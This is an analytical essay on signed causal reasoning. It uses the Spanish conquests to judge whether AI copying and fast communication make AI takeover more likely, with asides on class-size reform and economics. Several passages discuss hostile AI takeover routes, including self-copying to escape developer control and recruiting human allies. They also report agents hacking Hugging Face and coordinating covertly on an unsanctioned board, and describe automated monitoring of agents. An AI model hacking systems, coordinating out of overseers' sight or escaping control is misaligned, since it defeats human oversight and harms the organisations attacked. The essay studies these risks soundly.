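| Luck | Enabling in Mexico | Low | Cortés had narrow escapes, but nobody has counted the failed expeditions |

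## Reading the sign from the factor's role: scarce manpower

Once we know what a factor did in the precedent, we only need to know whether the new case has more or less of it to tell whether the difference strengthens or weakens the comparison.

| What the factor did in the precedent | The new case has more of it | The new case has less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling: made the outcome more likely | plus | minus |
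| Limiting: made the outcome less likely | minus | plus |
| Idle: made no difference | zero | zero |

The factor's name doesn't matter as long as we don't change it halfway through. If soldiers were useful, then "scarcity of soldiers" was a limiting cause and "number of soldiers" was an enabling one. A new case with plenty of soldiers has less scarcity and a larger number, so the sign is plus under either name.

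The table applies only if the factor would work in the new case as it did in the precedent. For example, a railway station helps to sell a flat only if trains still stop there.

### Signs along a chain of causes

Most factors affect the outcome through something else. The couple who sold their flat in January had few viewings because few buyers were looking, and that made a quick sale less likely. We can draw this as a chain of arrows and mark each arrow plus if more of one thing makes more of the next likely, or minus if it makes less of the next likely. The sign of the whole route is the product of the signs on its arrows. Winter reduces viewings (minus) and viewings help a sale (plus), so winter hinders a sale along this route. If winter also keeps rival sellers off the market (minus), and rivals make a quick sale harder (minus), then winter helps along that route, because two minuses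 make a plus.

Ordinary causal diagrams have arrows but no signs, so they cannot show the direction of an effect, according to *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to their use in epidemiology. Computer scientists call a diagram with signs a *qualitative probabilistic network*, and the idea goes back to an article that Michael Wellman published in 1990. In a shorter paper, Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, says that A positively influences B if

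Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x) for every x,

where x is any combination of the other circumstances. In words, B is at least as likely with A as without it, whatever else is the case.

The multiplication rule follows from ordinary probability. If A affects C only through B, and the other circumstances stay fixed, then

Pr(C | A) − Pr(C | not A) = [Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not A)] × [Pr(C | B) − Pr(C | not B)].

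Suppose a flat has a 30% chance of attracting many viewers in winter and a 70% chance at other times. With many viewers, the chance of a sale within a week is 60%, and without them it is 10%. The overall chance of a sale within a week is then 25% in winter and 45% at other times, a difference of (0.3 − 0.7) × (0.6 − 0.1), or −0.2. Someone who knew only that winter makes many viewers less likely, and that many viewers make a quick sale more likely, could still tell that the difference is negative, but not how large it is. This is useful in history, where people can often agree on the direction of an effect but hardly ever know the probabilities.

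The number of soldiers in an army can take many values. For such quantities, *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 2013) defines positive influence by comparing whole distributions. One quantity positively influences another if raising the first, all else equal, makes the second at least as likely to exceed any given threshold.

When a factor acts along several routes, Wellman adds their signs. Two pluses make a plus, and so do a plus and a zero, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, meaning the overall sign is unknown. Liu and Wellman's example is a flu shot, which makes flu less likely and a sore arm more likely. Both are bad for you, so the shot improves your well-being by one route and reduces it by the other. To decide whether to have it, you also need some idea of the size of each effect.

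All this depends on a condition called *monotonicity*: a link has a sign only if the factor never helps in some circumstances and hurts in others. VanderWeele and Robins (2010), in *Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference*, set out formal rules for signed diagrams on this basis. If one link on a route has no sign, the route has none either. (Wellman allows one exception. If another link on the route is zero, the whole route is zero, because no effect gets through.)

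Political division in the Americas fails the test because it helped the Spaniards in Mexico but hindered them among the Maya. Splitting "division" into two factors, each with its own sign, solves the problem.

A companion paper, *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009), distinguishes a strong form of the condition from a weak one. In the strong form, more of the factor never changes the outcome in the wrong direction in any individual case. Nobody can confirm this from data, because each case shows the outcome under only one value of the factor. Cortés, for example, landed once, with about 500 men, so historians can't observe what would have happened with a different number. The weak form requires only that more of the factor never lowers the probability of the outcome, given the other causes. That is enough here, because the sign of a difference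 depends on comparing probabilities.

A plus link means only that more of the factor makes the outcome "at least as likely", so the factor may have no effect at all. If we put a plus on the arrow from soldiers to victory, we are saying that extra soldiers wouldn't reduce the chance of victory, but we still don't know whether they would increase it.

### Marking where the two cases differ

A signed diagram describes how things work in one case. To compare two cases, we also need to record where they differ. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) shows how to do this for scientists who want to apply the results of an experiment to a different population. They start with a causal diagram that both populations share, then add a square labelled S with an arrow into each variable whose process might differ between the two. The result is called a *selection diagram*. Anyone who leaves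 out a square is claiming that the process behind that variable is the same in both populations.

Their main example is a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles, whose results the researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the cities differ only in age, the square points at age. The researchers can then weight the effect for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. If half the people in Los Angeles are older, it helps 20% of people there. If 80% of New Yorkers are older, it will help 26% of New Yorkers.

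In a variation, the researchers haven't measured age, but they notice that people in the two cities differ in how well they speak the language. Language skill is correlated with age but has no effect on how people respond to the treatment. The Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if the only reason for the difference is that New Yorkers learn the language younger, but it needs correcting if the difference reflects a difference in age. The observed difference could be the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know what caused it before they can tell whether it matters.

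A very simple diagram of the conquests would have arrows to "battles won" from the size of the invaders' own force and the size of their allies' forces, and an arrow from "battles won" to control of the territory. The fact that people can copy AI systems puts a square on the size of the invaders' own force, but not on how victories turn into control. A critic may well think that this would also be different for an AI, but that is a separate claim that needs its own reasons.

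Putting a square on every variable would mean that the two settings share no known mechanism, and then, as Pearl and Bareinboim note, nothing learned in one could be carried over to the other. They argue that researchers write so much about "threats" to generalization and so little about the assumptions that would permit it because listing threats looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism. "AI is different" is a threat of this kind, and it becomes much more useful once the critic says which variable should get the square.

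### A calculation with three causes

Signs give a direction but not an amount, so a numerical example helps show how the amounts behave. *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, by Holyoak, Lee and Lu, proposes a theory of how people reason from one case to another, including formulas for combining causes.

They combine enabling causes with a *noisy-OR* formula. Each cause has some chance of producing the outcome by itself, and the outcome fails to occur only if every one of them fails. For a limiting cause they use *noisy-AND-NOT*, in which the cause has some chance of blocking whatever the others would have produced. With two enabling causes of strength *a* and *b* and one limiting cause of strength *c*, the probability of the outcome is

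[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] × (1 − c).

(The full formula has an extra enabling cause for anything in the background that might produce the outcome. It is zero in this example.)

Suppose a concert sold out. The singer was well known (strength 0.6) and an early review was good (0.5), but there was a train strike that evening (0.4). The two enabling causes have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the strike reduces this to 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48. Two later concerts each differ from the first in one respect.

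| Concert | Calculation | Chance of selling out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first one | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 | |
| No train strike | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 | +0.32 |
| No review | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.12 |

An idle factor, such as the colour of the tickets, has a strength of zero, and changing it leaves the chance at 0.48.

In this example, the strengths of the causes affect the size of each change but not its sign. Removing the limiting cause cannot lower the chance of selling out, and removing an enabling cause cannot raise it. If the singer and the review had strengths of only 0.1 each, ending the strike would raise the chance from about 11% to 19%, because removing an obstacle has little effect when the enabling causes are weak.

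Nobody knows the strengths of the causes behind a historical event, so Holyoak and colleagues average over every possible strength, giving more weight to those that make the precedent's outcome likely. If we start by assuming that each strength, including that of the background cause, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the outcome has happened once, their equations give a probability of about 0.60 for a new case with all the same causes, about 0.90 without the limiting cause, and about 0.52 without one of the two enabling causes. So a single precedent is enough to tell whether a difference raises or lowers the probability, provided we have identified the causes' roles correctly.

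The noisy-OR formula assumes that enabling causes work separately, but in the conquests some of them probably depended on each other. Steel swords were little use against an empire without allies to follow up, and the allies had not defeated the Mexica without the Spaniards. If the outcome requires both of two causes, we should multiply their strengths. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.3, and losing either cause reduces it to zero, so the sign is still minus.

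### Copying AI systems

Cortés could not make more conquistadors, so he depended on whoever arrived by ship. By contrast, a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as it has computer chips for, and each copy has all the skills of the original from the start.

Companies already do this on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published figures on its use of *agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Ghaffary puts the figure at over 30,000 in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

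That is about sixty times the number of men who landed with Cortés, but agents and soldiers are not equivalent, so the comparison shows only that large numbers of agents are easy to obtain. Anthropic rated the agents' work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains the upper levels. At the second-highest level, an AI system does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude had reached this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. At the highest level, a system would notice a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involved. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached this level in any of the work it measured. These are a company's figures about its own product, and Business Today's *Anthropic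 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Anthropic also watches its agents. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. About 50 of the most serious cases go to a human reviewer each week. Such supervision does not always work elsewhere. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI, a rival, paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into the startup Hugging Face's systems.

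So copying is already a real difference for work that people do on computers. But these figures don't show that 30,000 copies, or any number of them, could plan and carry out a takeover of a state, or govern it afterwards. An argument from the conquests is about future systems, and it has to assume that they could do these things.

Governments and companies trying to stop a hostile AI could also run many copies of the systems they trusted. This would be another difference from 1519, with its own sign. It doesn't change the sign of the attacker's copying, because we find that sign by holding everything else about the new case fixed, including what the defenders have.

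We therefore need to compare two versions of the same future. In one, a hostile AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow. In the other, it can run only a few hundred, roughly the number of Spaniards who set out with Cortés, and everything else is the same. If the second AI would be less likely to take control, copying has a plus sign. The conquests can help us judge this only if we know how a shortage of men affected the conquerors.

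### Limits that are slack

A force can be short of something without the shortage making any difference. Suppose that how far an army can reach is the smaller of two numbers, the reach that its manpower allows and the reach that its supplies allow:

reach = min(manpower, supply).

If manpower is 100 and supply is 60, the army's reach is 60. Doubling manpower to 200 would leave the reach at 60, because the army would still run out of food there. Doubling supply to 120 would raise the reach to 100. Manpower is limited here, but the limit is *slack*, meaning that something else stops the army first.

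A limit is also slack if something makes up for it. If a siege takes 50,000 fighters and the attackers have 75,000 allies, it hardly matters whether they bring 500 men of their own or 1,000.

Relaxing a slack limit doesn't change the outcome, so the sign is zero, but a list of causes doesn't distinguish slack limits from those that hold the outcome back. A signed diagram doesn't either, because extra manpower never reduces the army's reach and so is marked with a plus even when manpower is slack. To find out whether a limit was slack, we have to look at the other limits and ask which one the precedent would have reached first.

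A factor that wasn't the limit in the precedent may be the limit in the new case. If the new army has supplies for 300 but manpower of only 100, manpower limits it, and doubling its manpower doubles its reach. An AI system doesn't need food or gunpowder, so some of the limits that stopped a sixteenth-century army would not stop it. But its copies need chips and electricity, and to do anything physical they need machines to control or people willing to act for them. If an AI had plenty of copies and almost nobody to act for it, going from a thousand copies to a million might make very little difference.

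### Whether scarcity held the conquerors back

The Spaniards had few men and would probably have done better with more. Cortés had no steady supply of replacements for the Spaniards he lost in fleeing Tenochtitlan, while the Mexica could recruit from a large population around them. He even took the soldiers sent to arrest him into his own army, which suggests he was short of men. In Peru, the men in Cuzco had to hold out without reinforcements because Manco Inca destroyed the forces sent to help them.

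On this evidence, scarce manpower was a limiting cause, so the ability to copy AI systems strengthens the comparison. There is good evidence that extra men would have made the Spaniards safer in the worst months. The evidence that they would have changed the result is weaker, since Cortés was attacking Tenochtitlan again within a year of losing half his force. He also defeated the Spanish force that came to arrest him, which had similar weapons and twice as many men.

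### Allies who made up the numbers

Indigenous allies may have made the Spaniards' own numbers almost irrelevant. By the textbook's figures, the army of 1521 was about 76,000 strong, so another 1,000 Spaniards would have enlarged it by just over 1%. If what mattered was the total number of fighters, the shortage of Spaniards was no longer holding the army back, and it had almost no effect in either direction on the chances of winning the siege.

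Small forces elsewhere have made up for a shortage of men in the same way. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal after the commander of the ruler's army changed sides and took much of it with him.

But the calculation counts a Spaniard as one more soldier, and he may have been worth more than that. If horsemen and swordsmen in steel armor could do something the allies could not, such as break an enemy line so that others could get through, then an army of 76,000 could still have been short of Spaniards. The minimum rule applies to different kinds of fighter as well as to men and supplies. Historians disagree about how much Spanish weapons mattered, so they will also disagree about whether the army was short of Spaniards.

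Cortés had no local allies when he landed, and he had to win battles to get some of them. His shortage of men must therefore have constrained him at first, and it stopped doing so only as the alliance grew. The shortage was most dangerous early on, when a single defeat could have ended the expedition.

Holding territory is a different outcome, and allies were a less reliable substitute there. People who wanted to be rid of the Mexica did not necessarily want the Spaniards in their place. Manco Inca had been their own puppet before he rebelled. With more men of their own, the Spaniards could have garrisoned more places and depended less on people who might turn against them, so for holding the sign is probably plus. (The same dependence works as a check on coups, which need soldiers who are willing to obey.)

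### Advantages of being few

Small numbers may even have helped Pizarro. Kokotajlo suggests that when Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro's 168 men at Cajamarca, he did not think Pizarro had the will, or perhaps the ability, to kidnap an emperor. Atahualpa would probably have been warier of 20,000 Spaniards. Macmillan's account, in which Atahualpa hoped to trap the Spaniards, also suggests that small numbers helped, because people try to trap a force they expect to be able to handle.

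The evidence from Mexico is much less convincing. By the time Moctezuma admitted the Spaniards, they had thousands of allies and had been winning battles for months, so he had little reason to think them harmless. They also claimed to represent a great king overseas, which may be partly why rulers agreed to see them. A ruler who believed this would have been thinking about the army that might come next as well as the one in front of him.

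Being few may also have helped the Spaniards by forcing them to make alliances. Cortés had to bargain because he could not fight everyone he met with 500 men. If he had brought 20,000, he might have crushed the Tlaxcalans and arrived at Tenochtitlan without them. The Tlaxcalans may also have preferred a partner who seemed too weak to dominate them, which would fit the newer histories, in which they joined the Spaniards for their own purposes. The best evidence for this preference would be a record of Tlaxcalan leaders giving the Spaniards' small number as a reason to join them. Without such a record, it is a guess about their motives.

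If either suggestion is right, a larger force has at least one route with a minus sign. More soldiers cause more alarm (plus), more alarm causes more resistance (plus), and more resistance makes conquest less likely (minus), so the route is negative overall. But more soldiers also win more battles, which is a plus. The signs alone therefore don't show whether a larger force makes conquest more or less likely.

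The effect of numbers on alarm is probably weaker for AI. Anyone can see an army of 30,000 marching inland, but nobody outside Anthropic can see 30,000 agents on its servers, and the public knows the number only because the company published it. An AI system could have the advantages of a large force without looking like one, at least to people who weren't monitoring the computers it ran on. The pressure to make alliances might weaken less, because however many copies an AI had, it would still need people for whatever it could not do through a computer.

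### The sign for AI

The best-supported sign for holding power is plus. The Spaniards depended on partners who could and did rebel, and a force that could make more of itself would depend less on such partners. The sign for winning power is between zero and a modest plus, because scarcity put Cortés in serious danger until he had allies but mattered much less afterwards. A minus is plausible at Cajamarca but doubtful elsewhere, and it is less likely to carry over to AI because copying can be done in secret. So the ability to copy AI systems is a poor reason to dismiss the conquests as a precedent, and may well be a reason to take them more seriously.

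The size of the plus depends on whether people would join an AI as the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés, which we can't learn from the sixteenth century. If many would, even an AI restricted to a few hundred copies could make up its numbers with human allies, and being able to run more copies would add little. If hardly anyone would, extra copies would matter much more, but the AI would also lack the allies who made up almost all of Cortés's army. Those allies were an enabling cause, so their absence has a minus sign.

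## Checking for opposing routes and changed mechanisms: slow communication

Slow communication looks like another limiting cause. A letter from Mexico took months to reach Spain, and an expedition in trouble could not quickly call for help. AI systems can exchange messages almost instantly, so this difference gets a plus in the table of signs.

But slow communication also helped the conquerors, because it made it hard for their superiors to recall them and for the peoples they attacked to warn one another. A sign from the table is therefore provisional. It may change if we find a route by which the factor has the opposite effect, another difference that alters what the factor does, or evidence that the precedent's mechanism does not operate in the new case.

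### How delay hampered the conquerors

While Cortés was away dealing with the Spanish force sent to arrest him, he could not supervise Alvarado in Tenochtitlan, and he heard of the massacre only after it was over. The Mexica were better informed; Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, wrote that Moctezuma knew about the new Spanish force before Cortés did.

The Spaniards besieged in Cuzco, Peru, in 1536 had no contact with Francisco Pizarro on the coast for months. Pizarro apparently sent the later of his four relief columns without knowing that Manco Inca had destroyed the earlier ones.

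The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean had to sail with the monsoon, which blows one way for half the year and the other way for the rest. Ships usually left India around January and reached Lisbon that summer. The next fleet left Lisbon the following spring and reached India that autumn, so a governor who asked the king for instructions waited about twenty months for an answer.

Slow communication could paralyse the command. In December 1508 Afonso de Albuquerque claimed the governorship, to which the king had already appointed him, but Francisco de Almeida refused to give it up and later imprisoned him. The dispute lasted until a fleet arrived from Portugal late in 1509 with an officer who could enforce the king's decision.

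### Orders that arrived too late

Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose Cortés to lead the expedition and told him to explore and trade. He changed his mind before the fleet sailed and tried to replace him, but Cortés left anyway. From Mexico, Cortés sent a ship straight to Spain to ask for the king's approval over the governor's head. When some of Velázquez's supporters planned to seize a ship and sail to Cuba, he disabled the rest of his fleet. (He had other reasons for this too, since men who could not leave had to fight.)

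The governor's force reached Mexico in the spring of 1520, a year after Cortés landed and about five months after he took Moctezuma hostage. The king approved the conquest only after it had happened, when he made Cortés governor in October 1522.

Slow messages were only part of the delay. Cuba is close to Mexico, but Velázquez needed time to gather ships and men even after he knew what Cortés was doing. Over long distances in the sixteenth century, soldiers and messages mostly travelled on the same ships, which makes it hard to separate the effects of slow news and slow transport. Today a government can send an order across the world in a second but may need weeks to move troops there. Software is an exception, because a copy of an AI system can travel over the same cables as a message.

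Albuquerque also benefited from distance. By Kokotajlo's account, he conquered Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, against the orders of a rival Portuguese commander. The king replaced him in 1515 after rivals at court turned against him, but Albuquerque did not find out until late that year, after he had secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf.

Two men who disobeyed and got away with it are not much evidence for a general effect. *Inadvertent Expansion*, by the political scientist Nicholas Anderson, has better evidence from a later period. Anderson collected 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion, and could classify 251 of them by whether leaders in the capital had authorised the acquisition beforehand. In 55 of those (22%), someone on the spot had planned and carried it out without permission, as British agents did in Sind in 1843.

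Anderson recorded whether each territory had a telegraph station connected to the global network when the great power acquired it. Acquisitions were significantly more likely to be unauthorised where there was no telegraph, even after he controlled for the passage of time and distance from the capital. This supports the idea that slow communication frees commanders to act without their superiors' consent.

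However, Anderson's data cover only successful acquisitions. When an officer seized territory and the capital quietly gave it back, the episode often left little trace in the records, so he could not collect a representative set of failures. The data therefore show what share of successful conquests were unauthorised, but not how often unauthorised attempts succeeded. They also don't show that the telegraph reduced the total amount of conquest.

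### Warnings that did not arrive

By 1510 the Spaniards had begun to conquer Panama, about 600 miles from the northern edge of the Inca empire. According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, the Incas seem to have heard nothing about the Spaniards until Pizarro first landed on the Peruvian coast in 1527. When Atahualpa went to meet Pizarro five years later, he knew almost nothing about the Spanish conquests to the north.

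Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Fall of the Incas*, however, says that Atahualpa's father, Huayna Capac, heard about the foreigners while on campaign in Ecuador in the 1520s and expected them to come south. The PBS account also warrants some caution because it takes much the same view as Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. In *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, Covey (2019) criticises popular accounts, particularly Diamond's, for exaggerating the importance of Atahualpa's capture.

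The sources conflict over whether the Inca court had heard of the Spaniards, but neither suggests that Atahualpa knew how Cortés had captured Moctezuma. Pizarro did know, and could copy the method at Cajamarca. Atahualpa needed a warning about that method, and a rumour of foreigners in the north would not have been enough.

The Incas lacked regular contact with Mexico, so "slow communication" is a misleading name for this factor. Their relay runners could carry a message perhaps 150 miles a day along the imperial roads, but faster runners would not have helped Atahualpa if nobody in Mexico was sending him messages.

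The lack of warning probably made Pizarro's ambush easier, but there is little reason to think that warnings alone would have stopped the conquests in general. Moctezuma received reports about Cortés for months, including news of his victories, and still let him into the capital. In the Indian Ocean, merchants carried news of the Portuguese from port to port, and Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut joined forces against them, but the Portuguese destroyed the combined fleet at Diu in 1509.

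### Adding up opposing routes

Faster communication would have helped the conquerors by improving command and reinforcement. It would also have hindered them, because their superiors could have stopped them sooner and the people they attacked could have warned one another. These routes have opposite signs, so the net effect is ambiguous under Wellman's rule for adding signs, and we need some idea of how large each effect is.

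Odds are convenient for this because they can be doubled repeatedly without the probability passing 100%, whereas doubling a probability of 60% would give 120%. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or one success for every four failures. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 4, a probability of about 33%.

The following numbers are invented. A hostile AI has a 20% chance of taking control in a world where messages travel as slowly as they did in 1519. Fast communication doubles its odds by helping it coordinate. Fast communication also lets defenders warn one another, which halves the odds, and lets the people responsible for the AI intervene sooner, which divides the odds by another 1.5. The two defensive effects together cut the odds threefold. The new odds are

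(1/4) × 2 ÷ 3 = 1/6,

or 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14%. Although fast communication helped the attacker, the overall sign is minus.

A smaller defensive effect reverses the result. If everybody had already received the warning, faster messages would add nothing, and the defence would divide the odds by only 1.5. The odds would then be (1/4) × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%, so the sign would be plus. If the warnings worked but nobody could recall the AI, the doubling and the halving would cancel, and the probability would stay at 20%.

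That last zero arises because two large effects happen to balance, whereas an idle factor has no effect at all. If anything weakened one of the two effects, the factor would again have a positive or negative net effect. So a critic who found that fast communication had made no overall difference in some past conflict could not conclude that it would make none in the next.

Multiplying odds in this way assumes that each effect changes them by the same ratio regardless of the others. This is a simplification, but the example only requires comparing the two effects. The sign is plus if communication multiplies the attacker's odds by more than the defence divides them by, and minus if it multiplies them by less.

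### Fast communication for AI systems and their opponents

There is recent evidence that AI systems can coordinate at scale without permission. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. This makes it hard to argue that AI systems would be unable to organise themselves, though it does not show that they could coordinate the takeover of a state.

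The route through command may matter more for AI than it did for the conquerors. Cortés took his army with him and could fight for months without hearing from anyone. An AI system that acts through computers in other places needs a connection to them at every step. Without fast communication, it could do very little outside the building where it runs.

Everyone else can use the same networks. A company that notices an attack can warn others within minutes, and a government can contact its allies the same day. But officials may then spend weeks disagreeing about whether to believe a warning. In that case, faster messages wouldn't speed up the defence, because the disagreement is what delays it.

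Recalling an AI system also differs from recalling Cortés. Velázquez could only send Cortés a letter ordering him to stop, which Cortés could ignore. Someone who controls the computers that run an AI system can switch them off without its cooperation, which should make a timely warning more useful than it was in 1519. But if the system had copied itself to computers that its developer did not control, the developer would be in much the same position as Velázquez. Whether faster communication strengthens or weakens the comparison therefore depends partly on whether the system could escape before anyone noticed, which we can't learn from the conquests.

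### When another factor reverses the sign

Opening a window cools a room if the air outside is colder and warms it if the air outside is hotter. The window affects the temperature by only one route, but the direction of the effect depends on a second factor, which makes this an *interaction*. Many interactions change only the size of an effect, as when steel swords were more useful to an army that also had allies. Interactions that reverse the direction are more serious here, because we can correctly identify a factor's role in the precedent and still get the direction of its effect wrong in the new case.

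The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for maximum efficiency, then meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. Fixing one fault while another remains can therefore make things worse.

For example, a paint factory with no competitors spends £20 making each tin, and to sell *Q* tins it has to charge 100 − *Q* pounds each. It makes the most profit by selling 40 tins at £60, whereas competing factories would push the price down to £20 and sell 80 in total. The table shows the net benefit to society, which is the paint's value to its buyers minus the cost of making it and any damage from pollution.

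| | One factory, 40 tins | Competition, 80 tins | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pollution | £2,400 | £3,200 | +£800 |
| £40 of damage per tin | £800 | £0 | −£800 |

The monopoly is harmful without pollution because it makes too little paint, but with pollution its restricted output happens to be the right amount, and competition doubles the damage. Someone who had studied only a clean industry would expect competition to help here too.

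The table of signs is based on the factor's role in the precedent, so it gives the wrong answer if another difference in the new case reverses that role. For each difference, we should therefore ask which other conditions the factor's effect depended on.

For communication, one such condition is trust among the people under attack. The Mexica sent envoys to the Tarascans, their western neighbours and old enemies, to ask for help against the Spaniards, and the Tarascans refused. After Tenochtitlan fell, the Tarascan ruler submitted to the Spaniards without a battle. News of a conquest helps the defenders if it leads them to unite, but if they are rivals, it may persuade each to make terms with the winner before the others do. If each victory brings the conqueror new allies, as in Kokotajlo's picture of takeover, fast news could speed up the takeover.

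The effect of fast communication also depends on what a commander's superiors want. It restrains him if they want him to stop, but helps him if they want him to continue and can send what he needs. In Anderson's data, authorised expansion increased during the late nineteenth-century scramble for colonies, when the telegraph network was also growing. This does not prove that the telegraph caused the increase, but it does show that governments with better control over their agents were capable of ordering conquests themselves. Likewise, a fast link between an AI system and its developer is a safeguard only if the developer would want to stop the system.

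### Whether the same mechanism operates

So far, we have assumed that the new case works enough like the precedent for the precedent's causes to matter. A difference can also cast doubt on that assumption. *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference* (Lee and Holyoak, 2010) reports an experiment that shows how a difference can strengthen the comparison under that assumption while making the assumption itself less plausible.

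They asked 45 students at the University of California, Los Angeles to read about tibulosis, an invented liver disease in rats. It came in two types, A and B. In each type, a hormone and an enzyme both tended to cause the disease, and an antibody blocked one of these two causes. The types differed in which cause it blocked. In type A, for example, the body produced the antibody in response to the enzyme, and the antibody then stopped the enzyme from causing the disease. In type B, the same thing happened with the hormone. (Lee and Holyoak swapped these patterns for some of the students.)

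The students then read reports on human patients and judged how many out of 100 similar patients would have each type. Some reports named the substances, such as "hormone A" and "enzyme A", so it was obvious which type of rat disease to compare the patient with. Others mentioned only "a hormone" and "an enzyme". From those reports, a student could identify the type only if the patient had the antibody, by seeing which substance it responded to.

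The table gives the average estimate, out of 100, for the type that best matched the patient. Where nothing in the report favoured either type, the table gives the estimate for one of the two.

| Report on the patient | Antibody present | Antibody absent |
|---|---|---|
| Substances named | 73.63 | 92.42 |
| Substances not named | 67.19 | 41.33 |

When the match was clear, removing the antibody raised the students' estimates, as it should, because the antibody helps prevent the disease. This agrees with earlier experiments on preventive causes. When the match was unclear, removing the antibody lowered their estimates, because it took away the only clue to which type the patient might have. In that condition, most students divided their estimates equally between the two types.

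When the antibody was present but the substances had no names, 33 of the 45 students used the clue correctly to match the hormone and enzyme to the right type. Leaving out the other 12 did not change the basic pattern.

The low figure of 41.33 mostly reflects the students' uncertainty about which type the patients without the antibody had, not a belief that these patients were healthier. So the antibody made the disease less likely and, separately, let the students identify which of the two causal models to apply.

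### Separating the outcome from the relevance of the precedent

We can separate these effects with a little arithmetic. Let *m* be the probability that the precedent's mechanism operates in the new case. Let *p* be the probability of the outcome if it does, and *q* the probability if it does not, which has to come from other evidence. The overall probability is

m × p + (1 − m) × q.

The table of signs covers *p*. A difference that makes the precedent less relevant lowers *m* instead, which moves the overall probability towards *q*.

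For example, if *m* is 0.8, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the overall probability is 0.5. Now someone points out a difference that removes a limiting cause and raises *p* to 0.75. If *m* stays the same, the overall probability rises to 0.62. But if the difference also makes us doubt that the new case works in the same way, so that *m* falls to 0.5, the overall probability falls to about 0.43, even though the outcome is now more likely wherever the mechanism operates.

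The ability to copy AI systems may be a difference of this kind. An AI that could do everything with its own copies would not need allies, which would put it in a stronger position than Cortés. But we could then learn less about how the AI might succeed or fail from the conquest of Mexico, which depended on alliances.

An advocate and a critic could agree on both points and still seem to disagree, because the advocate is claiming that such an AI is more dangerous than the conquistadors, while the critic is claiming that the conquistadors are no longer a good guide to it. The advocate may well be right about the danger, but would need evidence other than the conquistadors to support the claim.

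### Causes found only in the new case

A list of the precedent's causes omits any cause found only in the new case. The new case may share the precedent's mechanism and all its enabling causes and still turn out differently because something else intervenes.

This happened when California copied an education experiment from Tennessee. Starting in 1985, Tennessee randomly assigned some kindergarten pupils to classes of 13 to 17 and others to classes of 22 to 25, and kept the small classes through third grade. Pupils in the small classes soon had higher test scores, and the gains lasted for years, according to the education news site Chalkbeat. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) reports that state laws to reduce class sizes then became particularly popular.

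In 1996 California began to cut classes in kindergarten through third grade from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) found that the programme created 25,000 teaching jobs in its first two years. Schools filled many of them with people who had no teaching experience or no full certificate. Many experienced teachers also left poor schools for new jobs in richer areas.

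Jepsen and Rivkin estimated the separate effects of class size and teachers' experience by comparing changes in both across schools, grades and years. They measured the effects in standard deviations of schools' average scores, a unit based on how widely those averages vary.

| Change | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fewer pupils in a class | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| A first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience | −0.10 | −0.07 |

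A class that became smaller but got a first-year teacher therefore gained roughly nothing, but most classes did not make that trade. If, hypothetically, 30% of the smaller classes in a district had swapped an experienced teacher for a new one, the average gain in mathematics would have been 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.07.

California's smaller classes did raise achievement, and the share of inexperienced teachers returned almost to its earlier level within a few years, so this drawback mostly affected the programme's early years. The Hechinger Report's *Pandemic relief money is flowing to class size reduction* therefore goes too far in saying that California's effort failed. That claim is also hard to check directly, because California had no statewide tests before the 1997–98 school year to provide a baseline.

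The mechanism from Tennessee also operated in California. A limited number of schools can find enough good teachers for an experiment without much effect on other schools, but a whole state that hires 25,000 at once cannot. The reform itself produced the shortage of experienced teachers, and someone who looked only at the Tennessee classrooms would have had no reason to list that shortage as a limiting cause.

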